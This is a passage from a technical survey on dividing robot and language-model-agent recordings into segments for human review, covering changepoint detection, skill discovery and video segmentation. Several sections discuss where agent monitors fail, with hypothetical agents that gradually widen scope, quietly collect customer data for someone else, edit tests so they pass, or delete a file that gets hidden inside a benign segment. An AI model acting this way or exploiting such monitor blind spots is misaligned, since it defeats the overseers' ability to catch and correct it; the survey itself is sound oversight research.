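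Contact forces can show changes that position data does not. Karlsson, Robertsson and Johansson (2019), in *Segmentation of Robot Movements using Position and Contact Forces*, guided a robot by hand as it assembled an emergency stop button. They first grouped the recorded positions into clusters and placed a boundary between neighboring clusters, which gave three movements and two idle periods in the first demonstration. They then ran a Kalman filter, which estimates a steady value from noisy readings, on the measured force. A sudden contact makes the filter's estimate briefly wrong. They scaled this error by its expected variance and, at each peak, either moved a nearby position boundary to the peak or added a new one if none was close. The operator had to hold the arm where the wrist sensor would not register their grip.

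Karlsson and colleagues tested two demonstrations, and the robot could repeat both tasks from the resulting segments. They point out that the success of a segmentation is partly subjective.

*APPLD* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used a Bayesian changepoint method to divide a mobile robot's 52-second drive through a maze into four segments, which corresponded to a curved path, an obstacle field, a narrow corridor and an open space. The method's inputs were the average and standard deviation of the distances in each laser scan, along with the driver's speed and turning commands. The average and standard deviation were enough in this maze, but they would not distinguish places where both are the same.

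The best numerical test comes from recent work on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *When to Switch* (Yu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), PELT finds the points where an arm switches from one small skill to another, such as from approaching an object to grasping it. The signal consists of the changes between successive movement commands, plus the gripper command. The researchers standardize each number within the episode so that large movements do not drown out the gripper. Their cost function compares whole distributions of actions, not just averages, and β is 4. (*PRIMT* (2025), which uses PELT to choose frames for feedback, sets β to 20 with squared-error cost. The two values are not comparable.)

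They checked the boundaries on 300 simulated demonstrations, in which a script moved the arm and recorded each switch to a new target or gripper operation. They counted a boundary as correct if it fell within three steps of a recorded switch.

| Method | Boundaries per episode | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions | 5.0 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Low points in speed | 2.4 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
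| PELT | 3.8 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

PELT did far better than chance, while low points in speed did little better than random positions. However, a scripted arm moves more cleanly than one a person controls, and the scoring method allows two boundaries to match the same reference. Yu and colleagues also trained robot policies with each set of boundaries and compared the policies at one setting. Average success was 33.0% with PELT, 31.2% with low points in speed and 28.5% with random positions. This is evidence that the boundaries are useful for controlling robots, which is a different use from review.

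### When one decision produces many actions

A vision-language-action model often outputs several actions, called a chunk, each time it receives new images, and the robot carries out the chunk before the model receives more. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) object that a statistical boundary can fall inside a chunk. They wanted to find out which inputs a robot needs at each stage by replacing an input, such as the camera image, during that stage and rerunning the task. They cannot do this separately for two halves of a chunk, because the model chooses all the actions in a chunk from the same input.

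Their method first looks for changes in each channel of the robot's actions, after dividing the channel by its standard deviation. For a possible cut with n₁ steps before it and n₂ after it, the CUSUM statistic is

√(n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) × |average before − average after|

They keep the strongest cut in each channel if its statistic exceeds 5 and each side has at least eight actions. The square of this statistic equals the amount by which the cut reduces squared-error cost, so a threshold of 5 corresponds to β = 25. Without the scaling and the minimum length, the earlier step would score 6.1 and the drift 3.7.

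Kim and Park then combine changes that occur close together in different channels and move each boundary to the nearest query. For example, if a chunk has eight actions, a changepoint after action 21 moves to action 24. If two boundaries land on the same query, the stronger one stays. Any segment shorter than a chunk joins its neighbor.

An overseer who wants to know why a robot acted as it did has a similar reason to keep chunks whole, because the explanation depends partly on what the model saw when it was queried. But keeping chunks whole may move the boundary by up to half a chunk. With chunks of 20 actions, the boundary could be ten actions away from the moment when the gripper closed. Storing both the detected changepoint and the adjusted boundary preserves the original position. The same problem can arise when a language-model agent issues several tool calls in one response.

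### What to measure on a language-model agent

A tool log has no joint speed or contact force, so a monitor has to turn its text into numbers. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) combines three kinds of signal. The first is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text of each step, calculated here from its three-character sequences. The second is token surprisal, or how improbable the model's chosen words were. The third is information about the action, such as its type, its duration and whether it returned an error. A small network trained only on successful runs predicts the next step's numbers. CUSUM then accumulates the prediction errors separately for each kind of signal, and the monitor raises an alarm if any of the three sums gets too high.

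This monitor looks for one boundary, between normal work and failure, rather than dividing a run into subtasks, and its main tests concern task failure. Across nine collections of runs with real tools, it detected 48% to 100% of cases in which the agent repeated itself. It also detected 66% to 86% of abrupt changes of goal in four of the five collections that had them, but at most 20% of cases in which the agent received the wrong document. Removing token surprisal made almost no difference.

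Dubey also tried the monitor on a benchmark of runs labeled safe or unsafe, which comes closer to testing for misconduct. The monitor detected 31% of the unsafe runs. The rate was 51% for actions that used excessive privileges and only 4% for inaccurate information.

The delay was a problem on another set of failed runs, because 61% of them ended within three steps of the fault, leaving CUSUM little time to build up evidence. The right settings also depend heavily on the agent. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one model and used it on another, it ranked failed runs above healthy ones about as well as chance and raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration it ranked them well. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar problem: a CUSUM rule developed on one model detected only 6 of 18 drifting dialogues on a second model and 1 of 18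 on a third.

PELT can also divide a series of runs into segments. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) applies it to two measures across a population of agents: how similar their outputs are in meaning, and how much that meaning changes from one run to the next. Each segment contains at least three runs, so an overseer could use the segments to choose which period to examine but not which steps.

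Token entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when one word is much more likely than the rest. It is easy to obtain because language models already calculate these probabilities. *EntroCoT* (2026) uses high-entropy points to divide written chains of reasoning. In agents, however, a rise in entropy may only mean that a tool has replied. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) found that entropy rises sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool call. Cutting at these rises would mostly reproduce the step boundaries already in the log.

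Entropy also mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about substance. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) constructs an example in which it is uncertain whether a model will begin with a word such as "wait" but almost certain what it will conclude. Raw entropy is higher there than at a point where the conclusion is open. A monitor based only on entropy can also miss a loop in which a model repeats itself with high confidence, as *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) shows with constructed examples. That paper adds a separate measure of repetition. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) likewise weights repeated phrases more heavily than entropy in its score for each 64-token window.

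Tool names are easier to obtain, and a shift from mostly reading to mostly editing is a plausible boundary. But *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) found that tool names alone could not distinguish reasonable repetition from an unproductive loop. An agent that runs a test, edits a file and runs the test again produces the same sequence of names whether or not it is making progress. There is little direct evidence on how well statistical boundaries match the stages people see in agent logs. In *AgentPProf* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2026), one statistical baseline had a B³ F1 of 0.663, compared with 0.764 for a language model.

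### What changepoints miss

A slow drift may produce no boundary, or a boundary in an arbitrary place. If the earlier drift continues for one more step, to 6, the total that PELT minimizes is 28 without a cut and 27 with a cut after step 3 or 4. PELT now cuts the drift, although nothing in particular happened at either point. Online monitors can miss drift too. Dubey found that slow changes of goal escaped every monitor based on the surprise at each step, because each step was close to what one would predict from the previous ones. An agent that gradually widens the scope of its work could end up far from its instructions without any one step standing out. Removing the trend before looking for changepoints, as *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* does, makes sudden changes easier to find but discards the drift itself.

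Changing the penalty β can move boundaries as well as add or remove them, so segments found at different penalties may not nest. PELT cuts the six-value drift after step 3 when β = 10, but after steps 2 and 4 when β = 2. Running PELT at several penalties is still a useful check, because a boundary that remains over a wide range of penalties is less likely to result from the choice of β. For this reason, *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* repeats its analysis with penalties about 1.7 times smaller and larger.

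An agent can also change its purpose without changing the signal. It might read customer records for a report the user requested, then keep reading them to collect data for someone else. If the tool, the pace and the kind of text stay the same, there may be no statistical change. A robot arm can make almost the same movement to pick up the right bottle or the wrong one. Adding features to the signal can help if someone anticipates what will matter, such as the owner of each record or the label on the bottle. In Dubey's tests, a plausible but wrong number was undetectable from the monitored signals, and checking it required an outside reference.

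Finally, changepoint detection locates boundaries but doesn't label the segments between them. PELT can place a boundary after step 40 without indicating whether the agent started testing, changed its goal or encountered an error. Yu and colleagues used a language model to name the segments in their illustrations, but they didn't use the names to find the boundaries. PELT also doesn't identify when two separate segments contain the same activity. An overseer who wants to compare every grasp, or every attempt to fix a failing test, needs another way to match the segments.

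## Can recurring skills show where one unit ends?

Skill-discovery methods look for recurring behavior, so they can match segments that contain the same activity. If a robot grasps things in many recorded runs, a method can learn what a grasp looks like and place boundaries where each grasp starts and stops. Each segment also gets a label, which an overseer can use to find all the other grasps.

### How an option gives a boundary

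In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced the option, which consists of a set of start states, a policy, and a termination rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. Their example is a grid of four rooms connected by hallways. One option can start anywhere in a room and follows the shortest path to a particular hallway. Its probability of stopping is 1 in that hallway and 0 everywhere else. An agent using options chooses one, follows it until it stops, and chooses again. Every stop is a boundary, even if the agent chooses the same option twice in a row, so two grasps in succession are two segments.

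Some researchers look for options by letting an agent explore. The agent may search for bottlenecks, such as hallways, that it must pass through to reach other places. Or it may practice a set of skills that an observer can tell apart by the states they lead to. This work produces new skills but helps little with dividing existing recordings. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026), for example, assumes that each episode contains a single skill, and acknowledges that this assumption fails when an agent mixes wandering with purposeful movement.

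An overseer has to infer the options from a recording in which the activities are already mixed. In *Learning Options from Demonstration using Skill Segmentation*, Cockcroft, Mawjee and colleagues (2020) tried this in the four rooms. They generated 5,000 trajectories with random starting points and goals, divided them with a statistical method that also infers the number of skills, and recorded where each skill's segments ended. The method found four skills, all of which ended in or right beside a hallway.

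### Discovery of Deep Options

Fox, Stoica and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options*, infer options with neural networks. Their method, DDO, treats a trajectory as the output of a process with hidden parts. At each step:

1. If the previous option has just stopped, a high-level policy picks a new one based on the current state. Otherwise the previous option continues.
2. The option's policy picks an action.
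3. The environment moves to a new state.
4. The option stops with a probability that depends on the new state.

The recording contains the states and actions. DDO has to work out which option was active at each step and when it stopped.

Suppose a coding agent has two options. "Investigate" reads a file 90% of the time, edits one 9% of the time and deletes one 1% of the time. "Write" edits 90% of the time, reads 9% and deletes 1%. After each step, the current option has a 20% chance of stopping. If it stops, the high-level policy picks one of the two options at random, so the chance of switching is 10%. The log contains three reads followed by three edits. The three edits are 1,000 times more probable under "write" than under "investigate", while staying with the same option is only nine times more probable than switching. A boundary after the third read is therefore about 111 times more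 probable than all six steps belonging to "investigate".

Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so DDO has to learn them together with the boundaries. It starts with untrained networks and uses them to estimate, for every step, the probability that each option was active and the probability that it had just stopped. A forward pass collects evidence from earlier steps, and a backward pass collects evidence from later ones. DDO then adjusts the networks so that each option better predicts the actions it probably produced, and repeats both stages. This is a variant of expectation-maximization, a standard way to fit models with hidden parts. The standard version finds the best parameters in every round, which is infeasible for neural networks, so DDO only takes a small step toward them.

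DDO can also build a hierarchy by treating the options it has found as actions and searching again. In a version of the four-rooms environment, the first round found options that moved the agent up, down or sideways between rooms, and the second found options that took it to a specific room. A higher-level option can stop only when a lower-level one does, so the segments nest.

The test closest to oversight used recordings of eight surgeons using a robot to pass needles, suture and tie knots. Experts had marked what the surgeon was doing in each frame. Of the boundaries DDO placed, 72% had exactly one expert boundary in a 300-millisecond window around them, compared with 14% for random guesses. This measures precision but not recall, so DDO could still have missed boundaries that the experts marked.

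DDO's users have to choose the number of options. A follow-up method, *DDCO* (Krishnan, Fox and colleagues, 2017), chooses it by leaving out a tenth of the demonstrations at a time and checking how many options give the best predictions of them. DDCO also handles continuous robot movements, and Krishnan and colleagues used it to train a surgical robot to pick up a needle and insert it into artificial tissue. The robot succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 6 of 10 for the best alternative, which trained a separate network for each of the task's 15 time steps. The researchers say that the difference is not statistically significant, and the trials tested control rather than review.

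### Learning boundaries and labels together

*CompILE* (Kipf, Li and colleagues, 2019) finds segments by compressing a trajectory and then reconstructing it. One network estimates where the first segment ends, summarizes that segment in a short code, and repeats this for the remaining steps. A second network tries to reproduce the agent's actions from only the code and the current state. A misplaced boundary forces one code to describe parts of two activities, which makes the actions harder to reproduce. During training the boundaries are soft, meaning a step can belong partly to two segments, so the networks can improve them gradually.

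Kipf and colleagues tested CompILE on a simulated arm that had to touch colored balls in a given order. They trained the model on sequences of three balls and also tested it on sequences of five, giving it the number of segments each time. The baseline placed a boundary wherever the agent's action was surprising given the state.

| Method | Boundary F1, 3 balls | Boundary F1, 5 balls |
|---|---|---|
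| Surprising actions | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| CompILE | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| CompILE, trained with task labels | 0.997 | 0.993 |

These scores require an exact match. The version in the last row was trained with the target of each segment but not the boundaries. Knowing which activities a run contains was almost enough to locate the boundaries between them, at least in this simple world.

Codes learned without labels can describe something other than what an overseer cares about. In a grid world where the tasks were to visit or pick up particular kinds of object, CompILE's codes mostly represented locations. An overseer who searched for segments with the same code would mostly have found trips to the same area, whatever the agent did there.

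*Learning Robot Skills with Temporal Variational Inference* (Shankar and Gupta, 2020) removes the need to choose a number of options by representing each option as a point in a continuous space. Similar skills therefore lie close together, and the method can add as many as the data require. This suits skills that vary by degree, such as reaching a little farther, but the user must still decide how close two points must be to count as the same skill.

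### Options that last one step or the whole run

A model that only has to reproduce behavior may fit the data perfectly with useless segments. If options carry no penalty, the model can assign a separate one to every step. It can also explain the whole run with a single policy that never stops, provided that policy is flexible enough.

Researchers add terms to the objective to prevent this. CompILE assumes that segment lengths follow a Poisson distribution around a user-chosen typical length λ. With λ = 10, before the model sees any data, a segment of 10 steps is about 276 times more probable than a segment of one step, and about 730,000 times more probable than one of 30 steps. Shankar and Gupta reward the model for spreading probability across options unless the data favor one, which discourages it from putting everything into one option. DDO has a fixed number of options, so it can't create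 a new one for every step.

Each of these terms affects how finely a trajectory is divided, much as the penalty β does in changepoint detection. The length assumption is a problem for oversight because an act such as deleting a database may take one step, and CompILE gives such a short act its own segment only when the evidence is strong.

### When several segmentations fit equally well

There may be more than one sensible way to divide a trajectory into skills. If an agent always runs the tests and then commits its code, "test" and "commit" could be two skills or one skill called "finish". More recordings of the same sequence would not settle the question. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem.

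Qiu, Zheng and Zhang (2024), in *Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery*, try to solve it by asking what a subgoal is. They argue that it acts as a filter on behavior. Someone who wants to have a picnic shops first and then drives to the park, and a recording of successful picnics contains only actions that fit together in this way. The weather is different because it can influence what people do, but their actions don't change it. If subgoals are filters, the data should show three patterns:

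- With the current subgoal held fixed, the action still depends on the state.
- With the next subgoal held fixed, the next action still depends on the current subgoal.
- With the state and action held fixed, the next state does not depend on the subgoal.

In 100 simulated car trips, statistical tests strongly supported the first two patterns and found no evidence against the third. Each test requires a value for the subgoal at every step. The tests can therefore check a proposed subgoal, such as one a language-model agent declares in its log, but they don't produce one.

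Qiu and colleagues find the subgoals by looking for the smallest set of options that meets two conditions. Every segment must come from one of the options, and if the recordings show different actions in the same state, those actions must belong to different options. Cars that turn left at a crossroads therefore need a different option from cars that turn right, but one option is enough where every car does the same thing. Finding the smallest set exactly is computationally intractable, so their algorithm instead penalizes each use of an option and penalizes options that resemble each other. The car trips followed two routes that crossed twice, and the algorithm divided each trip into three segments at the crossings.

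This answer is more principled than a preferred length, but the user still has some influence because the definition also includes a maximum segment length. Without that limit, two options that each covered an entire route would meet both conditions. Qiu and colleagues add that they can't yet handle data in which subgoals and outside causes shape behavior at the same time, for example when the robot's body also changes.

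### Newer methods

DDO and CompILE now serve mainly as baselines. Their successors need less information about the actions or the number of segments, and some combine several of the older ideas.

*Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2026) presents LOKI, which divides robot trajectories into skills and needs only the name of the task each trajectory belongs to. LOKI first learns a limited set of behavior patterns and measures how clearly each step matches one of them. Behavior specific to one task tends to match a single pattern, while behavior common to many tasks matches several about equally well. LOKI then uses PELT to split the trajectory into large segments where the clarity of the match shifts. Within each segment, a second model tries to reconstruct short stretches of behavior, and LOKI proposes a boundary where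 the reconstruction error starts to jump. It removes the boundary if the segments on both sides turn out to be the same skill.

*Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) presents HiSD, a method that divides trajectories using only the agent's observations, not its actions. HiSD gives each frame one of a limited number of skill labels and favors giving nearby frames the same label. It then looks for repeated sequences of labels. If an agent playing Minecraft collects wood and builds a workbench before making a pickaxe, then does both again before making a sword, collecting wood and building a workbench become one larger unit. Larger units can contain others, so the segmentation can have many levels. In Minecraft and a simpler game based on it, HiSD performed better overall than CompILE and another older method, although both received more information.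 The reference labels came from changes in the player's inventory and records of interactions with objects, so the comparison favors boundaries that coincide with game events.

*Hierarchical Latent Action Model* (2026) learns during training when to end a segment, and its segments can be any length. The evidence that its boundaries are meaningful is an illustration in which a robot arm approaches a bowl, picks it up and puts it down, each in a separate segment.

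An overseer who already knows the steps of a task doesn't need to discover them from recurring skills. *TacUMI* (2026), which deals with robots that mount cables, rejects unsupervised discovery because it may produce ambiguous or inconsistent segments when people have already defined each skill.

### Using skills to monitor a robot

The closest work to oversight is by Willibald and Lee (2025), in *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery*. They use skills to decide whether a robot is behaving normally. A person guides the robot's arm through a task several times, and the method divides all the demonstrations together. It looks for two things that the steps of a skill have in common:

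- Intention: the steps lead to the same subgoal. The method compares the route the person took with the best possible route to each candidate subgoal. If the two are about equally good, the person was probably heading there.
- Constraints: measurements such as contact force and distance from an object stay within a characteristic range.

The method infers the number of skills from the data. In the main experiment, a robot had to slide a gripper over the side of a box, compress its springs and lock it in place. From three demonstrations, the method found five skills that matched the phases the researchers had described. At an overlap threshold of 50%, its F1 was 0.74. Bayesian online changepoint detection scored 0.35, partly because the force rose too slowly at first contact to register as a change.

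The monitor compares the robot arm's force and speed with the normal range for the active skill at the arm's current position. It raises an alarm if the measurements stay outside that range for 300 milliseconds. When the arm reaches the subgoal, the monitor moves on to the next skill. If an anomaly looks new, the robot stops and asks the user to confirm it and demonstrate a way to recover. The system attaches the recovery to the skill in which the problem occurred, so the robot can use it if the problem recurs.

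Willibald and Lee tested the monitor on four problems, all during the third skill. They also tested the same detector without dividing the task, and two video-based models: ConditionNET, trained on labeled successes and failures, and a general vision-language model. The table shows the percentage of runs that each classified correctly.

| Monitor | Arm pushed | Slide locked too early | Gripper pulled away | Box missed | No problem |
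|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With skills | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Same detector, undivided task | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| ConditionNET | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 33 |
| Vision-language model | 50 | 67 | 75 | 67 | 44 |

The undivided detector missed two of the problems entirely. Its perfect scores on the other two mean little because it also raised an alarm in every successful run. It had to use one model and one threshold for the whole task, even though a force that is normal while compressing a spring may signal trouble while approaching the box.

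This is direct evidence that dividing a task can help an automated monitor find faults. However, it comes from one task and a small number of test runs, and the faults were physical problems rather than misconduct. The monitor also used the segments to determine what to expect at each moment, so nobody had to judge a segment as a whole, as an overseer would.

### What happens to an act that occurs only once

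Skill discovery needs repetition, but an overseer may have only a single run and be looking for the one unusual thing in it. The overseer can handle a single new run by learning skills from earlier runs of the same task and applying them to it. Finding unusual acts is harder, because skill discovery methods tend to hide them.

The coding agent's log might contain three reads, one edit and three more reads. The edit is ten times more probable under "write" than under "investigate", but giving it a separate segment requires two switches, which together are 81 times less probable than staying with "investigate". The model therefore treats the edit as part of the investigation, by about eight to one. Two edits in a row would be just enough to get their own segment.

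If the agent deletes a file instead of editing one, switching options doesn't make that act any more likely, because both options delete files 1% of the time. The margin in favor of one long investigation then rises to 81 to one. An act that fits no known skill is even more likely to be absorbed into the surrounding segment than one that fits a different skill. An overseer who saw only the label "investigate" would have no reason to open that segment.

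Other methods lose rare behavior in other ways. Cockcroft and colleagues discard trajectories that end in unusual states, using a threshold of 2%. Willibald and Lee's method deletes any skill that doesn't appear in every demonstration. LOKI finds the most typical sequence of skills for each task and makes every trajectory of that task conform to it. If one run skipped a safety check, its labels could still include the check. HiSD forms a larger unit only from a sequence that occurs at least twice. This is less harmful because a one-off activity stays visible outside the larger units if the first stage gave it its own label. These choices make sense for teaching robots reusable skills, since robots don't need to learn a demonstrator's mistakes.

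Flagging low-likelihood steps would recover some of the information that the labels hide. After three reads, the coding agent's model gives another read a probability of about 81%, an edit 18% and a deletion 1%. DDO already calculates probabilities like these to fit its options, so a monitor could display the segment as "investigate, with one improbable step" and link to the deletion. An overseer might also want to know whether the agent was in an unfamiliar situation or did something strange in a familiar one. Willibald and Lee's monitor makes this distinction. If the arm is somewhere it never went in training, the monitor reports that it can't judge and requests supervision. It reports an anomaly only if the arm is in a familiar position and the measurements are wrong.

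Such a flag would also pick out harmless novelties and miss misconduct made up of ordinary steps. It would fail altogether if the misconduct were common. For example, if an agent often edits tests to make them pass, the method may learn this as a skill and give it a high probability. The labels would then be more useful than the flag, because an overseer who recognized the behavior in one segment could retrieve all the others with the same label.

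## What can video segmentation do with recordings of a robot?

Joint readings show that a gripper closed, but not what it closed on. Video usually shows both, and a person can watch it without any training in robotics. Computer vision researchers break up long videos in three main ways:

- Temporal action segmentation gives every frame a label from a fixed list, such as "pour milk" or "stir". A boundary falls wherever the label changes.
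- Generic event boundary detection, as described earlier, finds boundaries without labels.
- Key-frame selection picks single frames that represent the stages of a task. It doesn't mark where a stage begins or ends.

If a robot picks up two cups in a row, action segmentation may produce one long "pick up" segment, because the label never changes. Boundary detection can separate the two pick-ups, but it can't find all the others in the recording. Key frames are the fastest to review but leave out the most. In *EventVLA* (2026), a vision-language model (one that takes images and text as input) chose key frames with an average error of less than 10 time steps in episodes that often ran past 1,500. But the prompt specified how many key frames to find, which an overseer of an unfamiliar run would not know.

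### Why a frame classifier cuts too often

Most action segmentation methods classify frames. For each frame, a network estimates the probability of every action on a list, and the most probable one becomes the label. The usual training penalty depends only on the probability the network assigned to the correct label in each frame, so switching back and forth between labels in neighboring frames adds nothing to the penalty.

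Suppose a robot wipes a table (W) in frames 1 to 6 and puts the cloth down (P) in frames 7 to 12. The classifier's output is

W W P W W W P P W P P P

Ten of the twelve labels are right, but the output has six segments instead of two.

*Alleviating Over-segmentation Errors by Detecting Action Boundaries* (Ishikawa, Kasai and colleagues, 2020) corrects this with a second network branch. In its Action Segment Refinement Framework (ASRF), one branch classifies frames and the other estimates the probability that an action starts or ends at each frame. ASRF places a boundary wherever this probability peaks above a threshold, then gives all the frames between two boundaries their most common label. With a boundary after frame 6, five of the six frames in each half of the example already have the right label, so ASRF corrects the sixth.

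A false boundary often does no harm. If the second branch also proposes one after frame 8, the frames on both sides still vote for P, so the extra boundary disappears. This matters because the boundary branch is not very accurate. On 50Salads, a set of 50 videos of people making salads, only 37% of its boundaries were within a third of a second of a human one, and it found 63% of the human boundaries. The final segments were still much better than the classifier's:

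| Method on 50Salads | Frame accuracy | Edit score | F1 at 50% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame classifier alone | 82.6 | 68.5 | 66.7 |
| Short segments relabeled | 82.7 | 76.2 | 72.5 |
| ASRF | 84.5 | 79.3 | 77.3 |

The middle row shows the results of a simpler remedy, which gives any segment shorter than 15 frames (one second) the label of the segment before it. This also improves the scores, but Ishikawa and colleagues warn that it drops small actions.

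The vote can also introduce errors. Ishikawa and colleagues show a video in which voting made the labels worse even when they supplied the true boundaries. This can happen when the classifier is wrong about most of a segment and right about the rest.

Researchers are still working on both parts of the problem. *Combining Boundary Supervision and Segment-Level Regularization for Fine-Grained Action Segmentation* (2026) trains three different networks to recognize boundaries, while *Improving Temporal Action Segmentation via Constraint-Aware Decoding* (2026) applies rules to the output of existing networks. Both papers use kitchen videos that Ishikawa and colleagues also used, so their results don't show how well the methods work on recordings of robots.

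### Scores for boundaries without labels

The main benchmark for generic event boundaries is Kinetics-GEBD, which consists of short clips of human activity, each annotated by several people. They were told to mark boundaries one level below the activity of the whole clip. The strictest standard score counts a predicted boundary as correct if its distance from an annotated one is at most 5% of the clip's length. That is about half a second in a ten-second clip, compared with 15 seconds in a five-minute cooking video, so the rule is much stricter here. However, the benchmark compares each method only with the annotator who agrees with it best, which makes the scoring more lenient.

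*Training-Free Temporal Abstraction for General Video Understanding* (2026) compares methods on this benchmark and on TAPOS, which contains videos of Olympic sports. The table gives F1 at the 5% tolerance.

| Method | Learns from human boundaries? | Kinetics-GEBD | TAPOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DyBDet | Yes | 79.6 | 62.5 |
| DiffGEBD | Yes | 78.4 | 65.8 |
| FlowGEBD | No | 71.3 | 37.5 |
| STITCH | No | 69.9 | 31.2 |

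On everyday clips, methods that don't learn from boundaries marked by people score fairly close to those that do. They fall far behind on sports, where knowing the sport helps to locate the boundaries, and they could also fall behind on specialized robot work. *Exploring Multi-Order Self-Similarity for Motion Understanding* (2026) reports the best results yet for methods trained on human boundaries. It adds a motion module to an existing network, which raised the network's scores by 2.5 points on Kinetics-GEBD and 8.4 on TAPOS.

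Detecting boundaries live is harder because the rest of the clip isn't available. In *Online Generic Event Boundary Detection* (2025), an existing detector of actions in live video, adapted to the task, scored only 47.4 on Kinetics-GEBD. *Worth Remembering* (2026) narrows the gap between live and offline detection using a robot memory that stores surprising moments. Its method outperforms earlier offline methods overall, though they are slightly better at the tightest tolerances because they can use later frames.

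### Cutting by objects and by progress

A large change in the image is not always a change of action. A person leaning toward the camera alters much of the picture, while picking up a bowl may alter only a corner of it. Li and colleagues designed OTAS to handle both cases without labels. At each moment, OTAS compares the previous second with the next one in three ways:

- the whole image
- only the people and the objects they are handling
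- the relations between nearby objects that tend to be used together

OTAS accepts a boundary if change peaks in all three comparisons within about two seconds of each other, or if a change is exceptionally large. On videos of people making breakfast, its boundary F1 with a two-second tolerance was 44.5, compared with 37.5 using the whole image alone and 14.0 for cutting each video into equal pieces. Its lead over equal pieces was smaller, 37.3 to 24.6, on a set of instructional videos in which up to 83% of frames show nothing relevant to the task.

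OTAS would need some adaptation to work on recordings of a robot, because its object detector was trained on COCO, a collection of labeled everyday photos that has a category for people but none for robot arms.

*Universal Visual Decomposer* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) works directly with robot recordings. Its method, UVD, uses an existing network that converts each image into a list of numbers. Some of these networks learned from short videos of people completing a single action, so the distance between the lists for the current and final images tends to fall steadily as the action proceeds. The distance doesn't fall steadily in a longer video with several actions, because an action such as opening a drawer may bring the scene no closer to a final image of a plugged-in charger.

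UVD starts from the last frame and works backward. Let d(s) be the distance between frame s and the last frame. Going backward, d should keep rising. UVD looks for the latest frame h that breaks this pattern:

d(h) < d(h + 1)

Suppose the distances from frames 4 to 8 to the last frame, frame 8, are 2.8, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Frame 4 is closer to frame 8 than frame 5 is, so UVD treats frame 4 as the end of an earlier subtask. UVD then repeats the search using distances to frame 4. It also smooths the distances and requires a minimum gap between boundaries, because noise would otherwise create too many.

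Zhang and colleagues tested whether the resulting subgoals help train robots. In a simulated kitchen, robots had to do four tasks in an order they had not seen in training. With one of the image networks, UVD's subgoals raised the success rate from 3.5% to 18.8%, and randomly chosen subgoals did worse than UVD's. Like the robot-training test of PELT, this test provides evidence about controlling robots rather than reviewing their recordings.

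UVD also assumes that the last frame shows the goal. This is reasonable for demonstrations, and Zhang and colleagues kept only successful runs in their kitchen data. But if a robot drops a glass and stops, UVD would treat the broken glass as the goal and divide the run into stages of progress toward it. An overseer could supply an image of the intended result instead, but a failed run may never get close to it.

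### Asking a vision-language model

Robot developers now use vision-language models to divide more recordings than people could. The training data in *PDRVLA* (2026) includes subtask annotations for about 1.88 million episodes, or 20,101 hours of video. Some of these annotations came with the original datasets, and a model produced many of the rest. In a typical system, the model receives sampled frames and the task instruction, and returns a list of segments with start times, end times and captions.

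The prompt or annotation guide largely determines how finely a recording is divided. In *From Foundation to Application* (2026), the model treats grasping, carrying and releasing an object as one segment. It starts a new segment only if the object or the type of action changes, or if a sustained pause marks a new subgoal. In *RoboAtom* (2026), Wei, Wang and colleagues label picking up and placing separately, so moving a cup is two segments instead of one.

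Wei and colleagues provide the most detailed test of accuracy. Experts reviewed the annotations of 500 robot trajectories, which contain 4,018 segments. A predicted segment counts as correct only if it overlaps a human one by at least 70%.

| Model | Edit score | F1, ignoring labels | F1, label also correct | Cost per hour of video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.8 | 24.4 | 16.1 | $4.52 |
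| GPT-5.6-sol | 63.4 | 28.0 | 21.4 | $4.33 |
| RoboAtom-Anno-27B | 76.8 | 43.2 | 33.8 | $0.08 |

Wei and colleagues trained the last model for this work. All three models are much better at listing the actions in order than at timing them. The overlap rule is strict, though. The models received two frames per second, and a two-second action predicted half a second late overlaps the human segment by only 60% and counts as wrong. An overseer could still use such a list as a table of contents if the video player starts a little before each segment and stops a little after it.

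General models also tend to divide trajectories with few actions too finely and those with many actions too coarsely. The four models that Wei and colleagues analyzed produced about 1.5 to 1.7 times as many segments as the annotators when a trajectory had one to four actions. With nine or more actions, they produced about half to two-thirds as many, often because they merged successive actions. The caption of a merged segment may then mention only one of its actions.

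Transitions between skills are particularly hard to label. *DexStitch* (2026) tested two small vision-language models on recordings of people demonstrating skills for a robot hand. Both labeled more than half the frames correctly, but their F1 scores for recognizing movement between skills were 0.41 and 0.18, compared with 0.89 for a purpose-built classifier. When a hand was holding an object, the models usually labeled the hand as already using it.

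Captions can also be used to place boundaries. *Proprioception Enhances Vision Language Model in Generating Captions and Subtask Segmentations* (Suzuki, Shimizu and Ogata, 2025) used GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, to caption every twentieth frame of a simulated robot's work, and placed a boundary wherever two successive captions differed enough in meaning. Giving the model the joint angles and gripper position added details such as the direction of movement to the captions and made the boundaries more precise. But the method sometimes placed a boundary where only the sentence structure had changed, and it handled subtle changes in the scene poorly.

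### Letting one method propose and another check

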